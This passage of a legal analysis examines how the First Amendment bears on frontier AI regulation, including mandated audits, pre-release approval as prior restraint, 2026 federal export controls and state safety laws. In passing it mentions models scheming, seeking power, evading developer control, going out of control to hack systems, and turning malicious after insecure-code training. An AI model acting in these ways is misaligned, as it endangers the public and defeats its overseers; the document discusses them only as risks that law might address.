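A duty to admit an auditor mainly regulates conduct, since the developer has to open an account, provide documents and perhaps give someone a desk. The closest precedent is *FAIR*, the case about military recruiters, which also concerned access for outsiders. The law schools had also argued that the recruiters' presence violated their freedom of association. The Supreme Court answered that recruiters visit a campus for a limited purpose and do not become members of the school, so the school could still choose its own members and express its own views. An evaluator who tests a company's models does not join the company in any relevant sense either.

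Two developers have already agreed to host outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. These arrangements raise no First Amendment problem because the companies chose them. But they are useful evidence for a state, since a developer that has hosted evaluators voluntarily will find it harder to argue in court that their presence prevents it from speaking.

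The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Federal inspectors already work in slaughterhouses, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own at power plants. The more obvious constitutional objection to such a law is the Fourth Amendment's limit on searches. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, although it makes an exception for some closely regulated industries.

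Government evaluators would raise free speech problems of their own if they had unlimited access to a company's records. Engineers argue in internal messages about whether a model is safe, and sometimes about politics, and they might write less candidly if a federal official could read them. An official could also use that access to pressure the company. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its advocacy. An evaluator who hinted that a safety review would go faster if a chatbot spoke more favorably of the president would invite a similar suit. Congress could reduce both dangers by limiting evaluators to listed hazards and the records they need to assess them.

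Evaluators also ask questions, and requiring a developer to answer them compels speech. Courts have long accepted that governments can compel people to testify about facts, so an engineer who has to explain how a safeguard works has a weak First Amendment claim. She has a stronger one if she has to say whether she thinks the company should be building the model.

### Whose findings they are

An auditor's conclusions are the auditor's own speech, so a law that requires an audit but leaves the conclusions to the auditor does not make the developer express a view, even if the audit is full of opinions about risk. This is an important advantage over a law that makes the developer write its own assessment.

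Who has to report the findings also matters. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October 2026. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. If they found certain kinds of imminent risk, they, rather than the developer, would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. This would compel evaluators to speak, and to report a judgment. But they would have chosen to register, and they would report only a conclusion they had reached themselves. States already require doctors and teachers to report suspected child abuse, which also takes judgment.

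Requiring the developer to publish the auditor's report is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The company would have to distribute someone else's statement, perhaps one it thinks is wrong, and the Supreme Court has held that a utility did not have to distribute a consumer group's material with its own. Letting the developer add a rebuttal only partly answers this objection, because a company that would rather stay silent would have to respond to avoid seeming to agree. The state's best comparison is with financial audits. Since the 1930s, federal law has required public companies to file accounts examined by an outside auditor, and investors read the auditor's opinion next to the company's figures. Accounting standards are far more settled than AI safety standards, though, so a court might let the state require publication of an audit of whether a developer ran the tests it promised,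 but reject a requirement to publish a verdict that its models are unsafe.

The simplest solution is for the auditor or the state to publish the findings, so that the developer says nothing.

Developers might also object to paying for audits. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a fee that mushroom growers had to pay for advertising they did not support. An audit fee is easier to defend because it pays for an inspection, and the report only results from that inspection, whereas the mushroom program existed mainly to advertise. Mandatory audits have support in both parties in Congress. A Republican and a Democrat included them in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

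### The cost of confidentiality

A state that keeps reports secret reduces the burden on speech, but it can no longer use its usual argument for disclosure, that it informs consumers. The state may also have trouble calling the reports commercial speech. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013's summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models, and customers cannot use a secret report that way.

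Keeping a report secret from the public could help or hurt the state's case. A court that followed *Sindel* would see an ordinary demand for information and might apply very little scrutiny, while one that followed *NetChoice* could find that the report is noncommercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. The result would depend mostly on whether the report contained facts or contested opinions, so a legislature cannot remove the constitutional risk from a question just by promising to keep the answer secret.

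The state also needs a different reason for the law. It has a good one for incident notices, because officials cannot warn hospitals or investigate a theft of model weights unless someone tells them. For regular forecasts of catastrophic risk, the state would have to explain what officials do with them. An agency with no power to act on a forecast and no staff able to evaluate it would be much like California's attorney general, who collected donor forms that went unused.

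Under SB 53, as the committee described it, the Office of Emergency Services would publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it had reviewed. This would partly substitute for public disclosure, because the public would learn how often frontier models fail and in what ways without any developer having to make a public statement. But a hospital choosing between two models could not tell from the summary which one had failed.

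## Requiring government approval before a model is released

An approval requirement lets an official decide when a model can be released, a decision that requirements to publish a safety report or admit an auditor leave to the developer. In June 2026 the federal government twice restricted public access to new models without any new law from Congress, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval a formal condition of release. Challengers could attack each of these controls as a prior restraint.

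### Licenses to speak and licenses to sell

English printers needed a license until 1695. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court described preventing restraints of that kind as the chief purpose of the free press guarantee. Licensing threatens speech more than later punishment does. To punish someone for publishing, the government must prove its case in court, and by then the public has read the material and can judge whether the prosecution is fair. Licensing officials can suppress the same material by not acting on an application. They also have reason to be overcautious, because the public will blame them for approving something dangerous but will never hear about the harmless things they refused.

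The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, and the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new aircraft design. Approval can take years, but a drug is not speech, so the government needs only a rational basis for requiring it. Mark and Scher model what they call approval regulation on these agencies and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under it, a developer would have to make a case that its model is safe before training it, publishing its weights or selling access to it.

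*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) helps distinguish the two kinds of license. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, allowed newspaper racks on its sidewalks only with a yearly permit from the mayor, who could refuse one just by saying it was not in the public interest. The *Plain Dealer* sued without applying, and the Supreme Court ruled for it, 4–3. A newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year may soften its criticism of the mayor, and this would be hard to prove. A company can therefore challenge a licensing law on its face, before any refusal, if the law gives an official unlimited discretion and is closely connected to expression or to conduct commonly associated with it.

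The Court contrasted newsrack permits with building permits, which it considered a poor tool for censorship because officials rarely get the chance to use them that way. A mayor might get that chance if an unpopular newspaper wanted to build a new printing plant. The dissenters compared newsracks to soda machines, but the majority rejected the comparison because newspapers, unlike soda vendors, are in the business of expression.

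A frontier developer is closer to the newspaper in this respect, because it would need approval for each new model and people ask its models about the politicians who appoint the officials who would grant approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including restrictions on speech. A developer might therefore win a *Lakewood* challenge to an approval law that sets no standards, even if the court doubted that the model itself was speech.

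### The safeguards a licensing law needs

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction. The law set no deadline for the board, and an exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to start the court case himself. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, clearing the film had required six months. The Court held that a censorship system needs three safeguards:

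- The government must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
- It must either approve the film or go to court within a brief period fixed by law, and meanwhile it may only preserve the status quo.
- The court must decide promptly.

Even if Maryland's board followed these safeguards, it could ban only films that the First Amendment didn't protect, such as obscene ones.

The Court requires fewer safeguards when officials decide on permits without considering what anyone will say. Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people. Activists who wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana were granted some permits and refused others, and they argued that the city had to follow *Freedman*. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court unanimously held that the city did not have to start a lawsuit each time it refused a permit, because the same rule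 applied to picnickers and soccer players. The Court still required adequate standards and effective court review, and it found that Chicago had both. The city's ordinance listed 13 grounds for refusal, gave officials at most 28 days to decide and made them explain a refusal in writing.

*Thomas* excused Chicago from *Freedman*'s rules but not from having standards, so Mark and Scher read too much into it when they write that a content-neutral permit system needs no procedural safeguards. Park permits are also an awkward analogy for AI licensing. A group that is denied a permit can use another park or another day, while a developer that fails a federal review cannot release its model anywhere in the country. Evaluators also read a model's answers to dangerous questions, whereas park officials never read the speeches. A government relying on *Thomas* would have to persuade the court that evaluators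 are judging what the model can do and not what it says.

### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

In June 1971, the Nixon administration went to court to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, 6–3, after the *Times* had been under court orders for 15 days. Its short, unsigned opinion held that the government had not met its heavy burden. Mark and Scher attribute to the Court a test that allows the government to block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, which only Justice Byron White joined, although lawyers often treat them as the rule. Some justices in the majority also stressed that Congress had not authorized the government to seek such an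 order.

Eight years after the Pentagon Papers case, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were history, whereas the article contained technical information that might help another country build the bomb sooner. The Atomic Energy Act also expressly allowed the government to ask for an injunction. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed the order.

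*Progressive* is the best precedent for restraining AI information that could help cause mass casualties, but it is one trial judge's preliminary ruling and binds no other court. Judge Warren could also read the article, and experts could argue about particular passages, whereas a government trying to stop a model's release has to predict what users will get out of it. Test results would help, especially if evaluators had already obtained a workable weapon design from the model. Without them, the government's case would look more like the vague forecasts of harm that failed in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case.

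### Approving models and classifying research

Mark and Scher consider two ways for the government to contain dangerous AI. It could require approval before a company releases a model, or it could classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does with the design of nuclear weapons. Under that act, some information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government.

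Mark and Scher call classifying research a "classic" prior restraint and expect a court to apply Justice Stewart's test, which requires that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. A paper on a new training method is plainly speech, since researchers write papers to explain ideas to each other. The government knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI. The government now has more evidence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, refers to many recent incidents in which models went out of control and hacked other systems. But hacking a company does not irreparably damage the nation, and the government would still have to connect the damage to a particular paper.

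Mark and Scher call government approval of releases an "administrative" prior restraint and think it can survive a First Amendment challenge with good procedure. They argue that safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or scheming, rather than ideas. Their example of real censorship is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. They concede that a rule about bioweapon instructions might be content-based and face strict scrutiny. To help it pass, they would base the thresholds on developers' own safety frameworks, as evidence that the rule restricts no more than necessary. They would also cite *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the government did not have to show that a terrorist attack was imminent.

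The distinction between research and releases is sensible, but the two labels oversimplify it. Maryland's film board was an administrative licensing system, and following the right procedure would not have allowed it to ban a lawful film. If a model is fully protected speech, the government needs both a fair procedure and a sufficient reason to stop its release. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, describes the revised version of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) on its website as a starting point on a topic outside its team's expertise.

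Mark and Scher also raise a difficulty for their own view. If an agency makes a developer retrain a model to pass a biosecurity test, the model's answers about politics might change too. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. Mark and Scher expect a better understanding of training to reduce such side effects. A court would probably treat a change in political answers as an incidental burden on speech, unless officials had intended it.

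Classification remains a greater threat to free speech than pre-release approval, because it stops people from discussing an idea at all. A developer whose model fails a review can still publish a paper about the model, criticize the agency's reasoning and lobby Congress to change the law.

### If a language model is pure speech

Requiring government approval before release would be much harder to defend if Paradis is right that a language model is a compilation of human speech, because strict scrutiny would then apply. Refusing to approve a model would resemble refusing to let a publisher sell an encyclopedia.

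Paradis does not think this would leave AI unregulated. He notes that laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny in national security cases, and that the laws on libel, obscenity and trade secrets would still apply to models. But those laws mostly punish or restrain particular material after someone has shown what is wrong with it. An approval rule holds back every model above a threshold, including the harmless ones, until the government finishes its review. Courts have distrusted this feature of licensing more than any other. Another approach would be to regulate the algorithms that run a model, which Paradis distinguishes from the model itself. He thinks the government could restrict algorithms designed to behave unpredictably without violating the First Amendment.

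The cases on computer code weigh against Paradis's view, as Salib and colleagues argue, but none concerned a language model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That is good advice for anyone drafting a bill. With these protections, an agency working to a deadline may run out of time to assess a dangerous model, but a court could strike down the whole system if Congress leaves them out.

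### Published weights and access through a server

A developer can release a model by publishing its weights, so that anyone can download and run it, or by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access. Mark and Scher analyze an approval requirement for either kind of release as an administrative prior restraint, but the arguments on each side differ between the two.

Publishing weights looks more like speech, because the developer gives everyone the same file and researchers study it. An export rule that required a license to publish weights would raise the same problem as the encryption rules in *Bernstein*, which the Ninth Circuit's withdrawn opinion faulted for lacking firm deadlines and court review. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate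 open-weight models.

The government also has a stronger reason to act early here. Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, so a punishment after release would come too late to prevent harm. The end of the *Progressive* case shows the limit of this argument, though. If a foreign developer has already published a comparable model, an American ban achieves little, and a court applying heightened scrutiny would expect the government to justify the burden.

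Selling access to a model is easier to describe as a service. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), which concerned a publisher of investment newsletters, three justices thought the government could license people who advise individual clients but not people who publish the same advice for everyone. A model on a company's servers answers each user separately, as an adviser does. *Chiles* has since made this analogy riskier to rely on, because the Supreme Court refused to treat a counselor's talk with her clients as mere conduct.

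The government also has milder options when a model runs on a server. It could require the developer to monitor users, block certain requests or limit some features to customers it has checked. The developer can also shut off access within minutes if something goes wrong. An agency that refused to allow any access would have to explain why these measures were not enough. Users could object too, since they have their own right to receive information. A single rule covering both server access and published weights would therefore be hard to defend. A drafter would do better to require approval for publishing weights and allow supervised access during the review.

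### The federal controls of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order said it did not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A program that companies can really decline raises few First Amendment problems.

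Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic restored them on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch in July.

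Think tanks on both the left and the right regard mandatory government approval before a model's release as licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes it as a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

If a court treated these controls as a license to speak, they would be hard to defend under *Lakewood*. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered. A judge cannot check whether an official followed criteria that nobody outside the program may read. In an example from the Center for American Progress, officials could let the Republican National Committee, as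 a "trusted partner," use a new model before an election and keep it from the Democrats, without anyone finding out.

The lack of a statute is another weakness. An analysis in Just Security, an online journal, argued in June that courts would immediately stop any permit system without a plausible legal basis. The export controls are less vulnerable to this objection, because Congress has long allowed the Commerce Department to restrict exports. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for court review of agencies. A company therefore has fewer ways to challenge a control as arbitrary, which makes a constitutional claim more important.

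The government would argue that it was dealing with a hacking tool, that its interest was unrelated to any opinion a model might express, and that the restriction lasted only 19 days. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government's defense would be respectable under intermediate scrutiny, but it would have to explain why a measure aimed at foreigners had to leave Americans without the models.

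Anthropic could also have claimed that the controls were retaliation for its public criticism of the government, an argument that does not depend on whether models are speech. The company had been in a dispute with the administration over limits on military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expressed suspicion that the controls had more to do with this feud than with security. A company's public criticism of the government is speech on any theory, and officials may not punish it by restricting the company's products. But Anthropic would need evidence that officials meant to retaliate, and Mythos's known hacking abilities gave them an obvious lawful reason for the controls.

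Since then the administration has preferred agreements. In September it announced an accord with the industry and another executive order, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

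### Challenging an informal request

A company may be able to sue even if an official only asks, rather than orders, it to delay releasing a model. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban anything wrote to a book distributor listing titles it considered unsuitable for young readers. A police officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done about them. The Supreme Court held that this was an informal system of censorship, and that distributors who stopped selling the books had not done so voluntarily.

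The Court applied the same idea in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's insurance regulator, told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that officials may criticize a speaker and try to persuade others, but may not coerce them. A challenger must show conduct that people could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient felt threatened and whether anyone mentioned consequences.

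OpenAI would have had some good evidence under this test. Two weeks earlier, the government had shown that it could take a rival's models off the market, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". But no public account describes a threat about GPT-5.6, and OpenAI said that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. That statement would make it harder for OpenAI to convince a judge that it had no choice.

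The larger obstacle to a First Amendment claim is showing that officials meant to suppress speech. If they asked OpenAI to delay releasing a model because they feared cyberattacks, they did not have that purpose unless releasing the model is itself speech.

Few companies would sue, since they need the same officials' goodwill for their next model. Users would struggle to sue in their place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who said federal officials had pressured social media platforms to remove their posts lacked standing, because they could not trace the removals to the officials. The prospect of damages is not much of an incentive either. In 2025, when the NRA's case returned to the Second Circuit, the court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer could still ask for an injunction, but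 GPT-5.6 was generally available within about two weeks, probably before a judge would have ruled.

### Approval bills in Congress

A statute would at least make these decisions public. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in what happens if the government does nothing.

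The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing. If the agency never answered, the model would stay off the market unless the bill set a deadline, so this proposal is the most vulnerable to a challenge based on *Freedman*. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would have a great deal of discretion unless the standards defined unacceptable danger. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it less burdensome for companies. But if an agency can block a model without such standards, the developer may have trouble showing a court that the agency was wrong.

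A similar bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to an Energy Department program for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

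The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a milder design. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and a developer could release its model if the center missed the deadline. The institute considers this a weakness because the requirement would have force only if the center had enough staff to keep up. It would also make the requirement easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge, because delays at an understaffed agency could not prevent anyone from speaking.

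### Two versions of a 90-day review

Consider two federal laws that both require a review before release and that the government expects to take about 90 days.

Under the law with limits, the agency may refuse a model only if the model crosses a written threshold. The threshold might be that the model helps untrained people complete specified steps in making a listed pathogen, or that it breaks into a standard test network without human help. The agency must give its reasons in writing. If it has not decided by day 90, the developer may release the model. If the agency refuses, it must go to court within five days and prove that the model crossed the threshold, and the judge must rule within 30 days.

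Under the version of the law without limits, nobody may release a model until the Commerce Secretary is satisfied that the release is "in the national interest". The 90-day period for a decision is only a target. The Secretary does not have to give reasons, and a developer that objects must bring an ordinary lawsuit, which could outlast the model's commercial life.

| How a court sees the release of a model | Review with limits | Review without limits |
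|---|---|---|
| Like selling a drug, with no close link to expression | Survives | Probably survives, unless the Secretary uses it to punish a company's views |
| As conduct closely tied to expression, under a content-neutral rule | Probably survives | Probably fails on its face under *Lakewood* |
| As protected speech, under a content-based rule | Uncertain | Fails |

The result is uncertain and depends partly on the length of the wait. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld a law on seizing obscene imports by reading deadlines into it. The government had 14 days to go to court, and the court had 60 more to decide. A wait of 90 days before a case begins is long by comparison. The agency could reply that a censor can watch a film in two hours, while testers may need weeks to find out what a model can do. The developer would then point to the June executive order, in which the government asked for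 no more than 30 days.

If the court applied strict scrutiny, shortening the review would not be enough. The agency would still have to prove that the model creates a grave danger and that no milder measure, such as supervised access through the developer's servers, would deal with it. The agency might succeed with a model that had just helped novices through the hardest steps of making a pathogen. If a model had crossed only the hacking threshold, the developer could offer to give it first to companies that defend computer networks, and a judge might well find that sufficient.

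## Testing the California, New York and Illinois laws clause by clause

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to produce documents, not to get approval before release. New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one "core regulatory template". A ruling against a clause in one state would give challengers an argument against the same clause in the other two.

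### Who the laws cover and what counts as a catastrophe

The main definitions are nearly identical in California's SB 53 (AGORA's copy of the enacted statute, *California SB 53*, 2025), New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or starts to.

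Most of the duties and the main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York's law.

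These thresholds don't depend on the content of a model's output, but a developer could still argue that the state has singled out a few speakers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few large newspapers. But that tax applied to the press, and a legislature has an obvious safety reason to start with the most powerful models.

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

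- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form. This exception supports the states' claim that they are worried about dangerous capabilities, not textbook knowledge. Applying the rest of the definition requires judgment, since no test measures the chance that a break-in will cause a billion dollars in damage.

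### Where the three laws differ

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| What a framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
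| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Statement to file before operating | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The start date of California's law comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed the amendment that replaced its text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

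Under the Illinois act, developers need no framework until 2028, but the act sets no separate date for model cards or incident reports, so those duties apparently begin when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A challenge to them could come well before a challenge to the audits.

In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to warn the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

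California may eventually require audits too. In September, Governor Newsom gave state agencies until November 16 to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and other measures (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

### Eight duties and the arguments over them

The tests in this table are predictions, since no court has yet ruled on any of these clauses.

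| Duty | Who receives the result | Fact or judgment | Likely test | Strongest attack | Best defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | The public | Mostly the developer's own procedures | *Central Hudson*; perhaps strict scrutiny for topics unrelated to a product | It makes a company state its views on catastrophe | The company sets its own thresholds and methods |
| Follow the framework | Nobody | Neither; this is conduct | Rational basis | The state enforces promises it made the company write | The company chose the promises and may change them |
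| Publish a model card's basic facts | The public | Fact | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | A company that is not advertising may stay silent | Buyers need basic facts about a product |
| Summarize risk assessments in the card | The public | Both | *Central Hudson* for test results; strict scrutiny for forecasts | It compels opinions, as California's climate-risk law did | Results describe the hazards of the company's own product |
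| Report incidents | State officials | Mostly fact | Lenient review or *Central Hudson* | Filing a report concedes that the model is dangerous | Other industries file accident reports |
| Send assessments of internal use to the state | State officials, in confidence | Mostly judgment | Unsettled | Confidentiality did not save the assessments in *NetChoice* | The subject is the company's own security |
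| Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois only) | The auditor, then the state and the public | The auditor's judgment | Rational basis for access; a harder test for publication | The company must publish its critic's report | The audit checks compliance, as a financial audit does |
| Avoid false statements | Anyone | Both | None for misleading advertising; strict scrutiny for political speech | It can punish an honest opinion | It covers only material statements and has a good-faith exception |

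**The framework.** Most of the framework's ten topics concern procedure, such as how the developer sets danger thresholds, responds to incidents or decides whether to release a model. Two are harder to defend as product information because they concern models that no customer can buy. A developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The state could reply that a company that loses control of its internal models may also ship unsafe products.

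The phrase "in detail" in New York's law gives the state's attorney general more to enforce. It also gives developers some basis to complain about the burden and to ask how much detail is enough.

The rule on changes raises a less obvious problem. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification" within 30 days. If it dropped a safeguard because a competitor had released a similar model without one, it would have to say publicly how much risk it will accept to keep up. That goes well beyond the costs and profits that Oregon required drug makers to explain.

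A single sentence in each law requires the developer to write, implement, comply with and publish the framework. If a court blocked the publication requirement, it could in principle strike that verb and leave the other three in force. New York's severability clause makes this easiest, because it lets a court confine its judgment to a "clause" or "sentence".

**Incident reports.** All three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. This definition keeps the duty close to ordinary accident reporting, which makes the duty easier to defend. The 72-hour deadline is more demanding than California's 15 days because a developer may have to explain why an incident qualifies before its engineers understand what happened. The developer can amend the report later.

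The New York law also says a large developer may argue that someone else was responsible for any harm. An express rule that a report is not an admission, like the Food and Drug Administration's, would protect developers more clearly.

The Illinois act requires an auditor with no financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from tying the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

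The auditor's findings mostly concern compliance, so the Illinois law's weak point is the requirement that the developer publish them. Within 30 days, the developer must post the auditor's report, with redactions, and its own summary of the findings. It must also send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Since the agency will already have a copy fit for publication, it could post the report itself. A court applying strict scrutiny would probably ask why Illinois did not choose that option. Illinois could fix the problem with a one-sentence amendment.

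The **ban on false statements** is the only one of the eight duties that restricts speech directly. Its first part forbids a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This part is not limited to advertising or the documents the law requires, so it could cover a chief executive's interview or testimony to a Senate committee. The exception protects a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. It would not protect an executive who said, sincerely but unreasonably, that her company's models could never help a terrorist.

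The state may punish a company for misleading its customers, but it has much less power to punish an honest opinion in a political debate. A developer prosecuted for such an opinion would have a strong as-applied challenge. A legislature could avoid the problem by exempting sincere opinions, but the state would then have to prove that a developer who made an absurdly optimistic claim didn't believe it.

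### The statement to file before operating

The New York and Illinois laws each impose a ninth duty that looks something like a licensing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the program's costs. The penalty is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid amount.

The statement covers the company's names, offices, contacts and major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent or has owned that much within the past five years. These are ordinary facts for a business to report, and a court is unlikely to accept that investors in a company resemble donors to a controversial cause.

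A developer could argue instead that the state is making it register before it speaks. In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule requiring a permit to promote a cause door to door, even though permits were free and the village issued them routinely. But the Court was concerned about religious and political speech, and suggested that a rule limited to commercial activity and fundraising might have been better tailored.

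The developer would first have to show that releasing a model is speech. Even then, neither law expressly lets officials reject a complete statement. The requirement to provide "all the information required by" the agency is more doubtful. If officials kept adding questions and treated a statement as incomplete until they liked the answers, the filing rule could begin to work as an approval rule. A fixed list of questions would remove that danger.

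### One model card from beginning to end

Suppose a large developer releases a model in all three states in March 2028, after the Illinois framework duty has begun. Its card contains these lines, along with the company's website and a way to contact it:

1. Released March 2, 2028. Works in 40 languages. Produces text and images.
2. Intended for programming, research and office work.
3. Users may not use it to build weapons or break into computers.
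4. In 7 of 20 attempts, the model took over a practice company network without human help.
5. An outside laboratory ran 5 of our 12 assessments.
6. The result in line 4 crossed the second of our three cyberattack thresholds, so only customers whose identity we have checked can use the model's hacking features.
7. We judge that the remaining catastrophic risk is low and that the model's benefits justify it.

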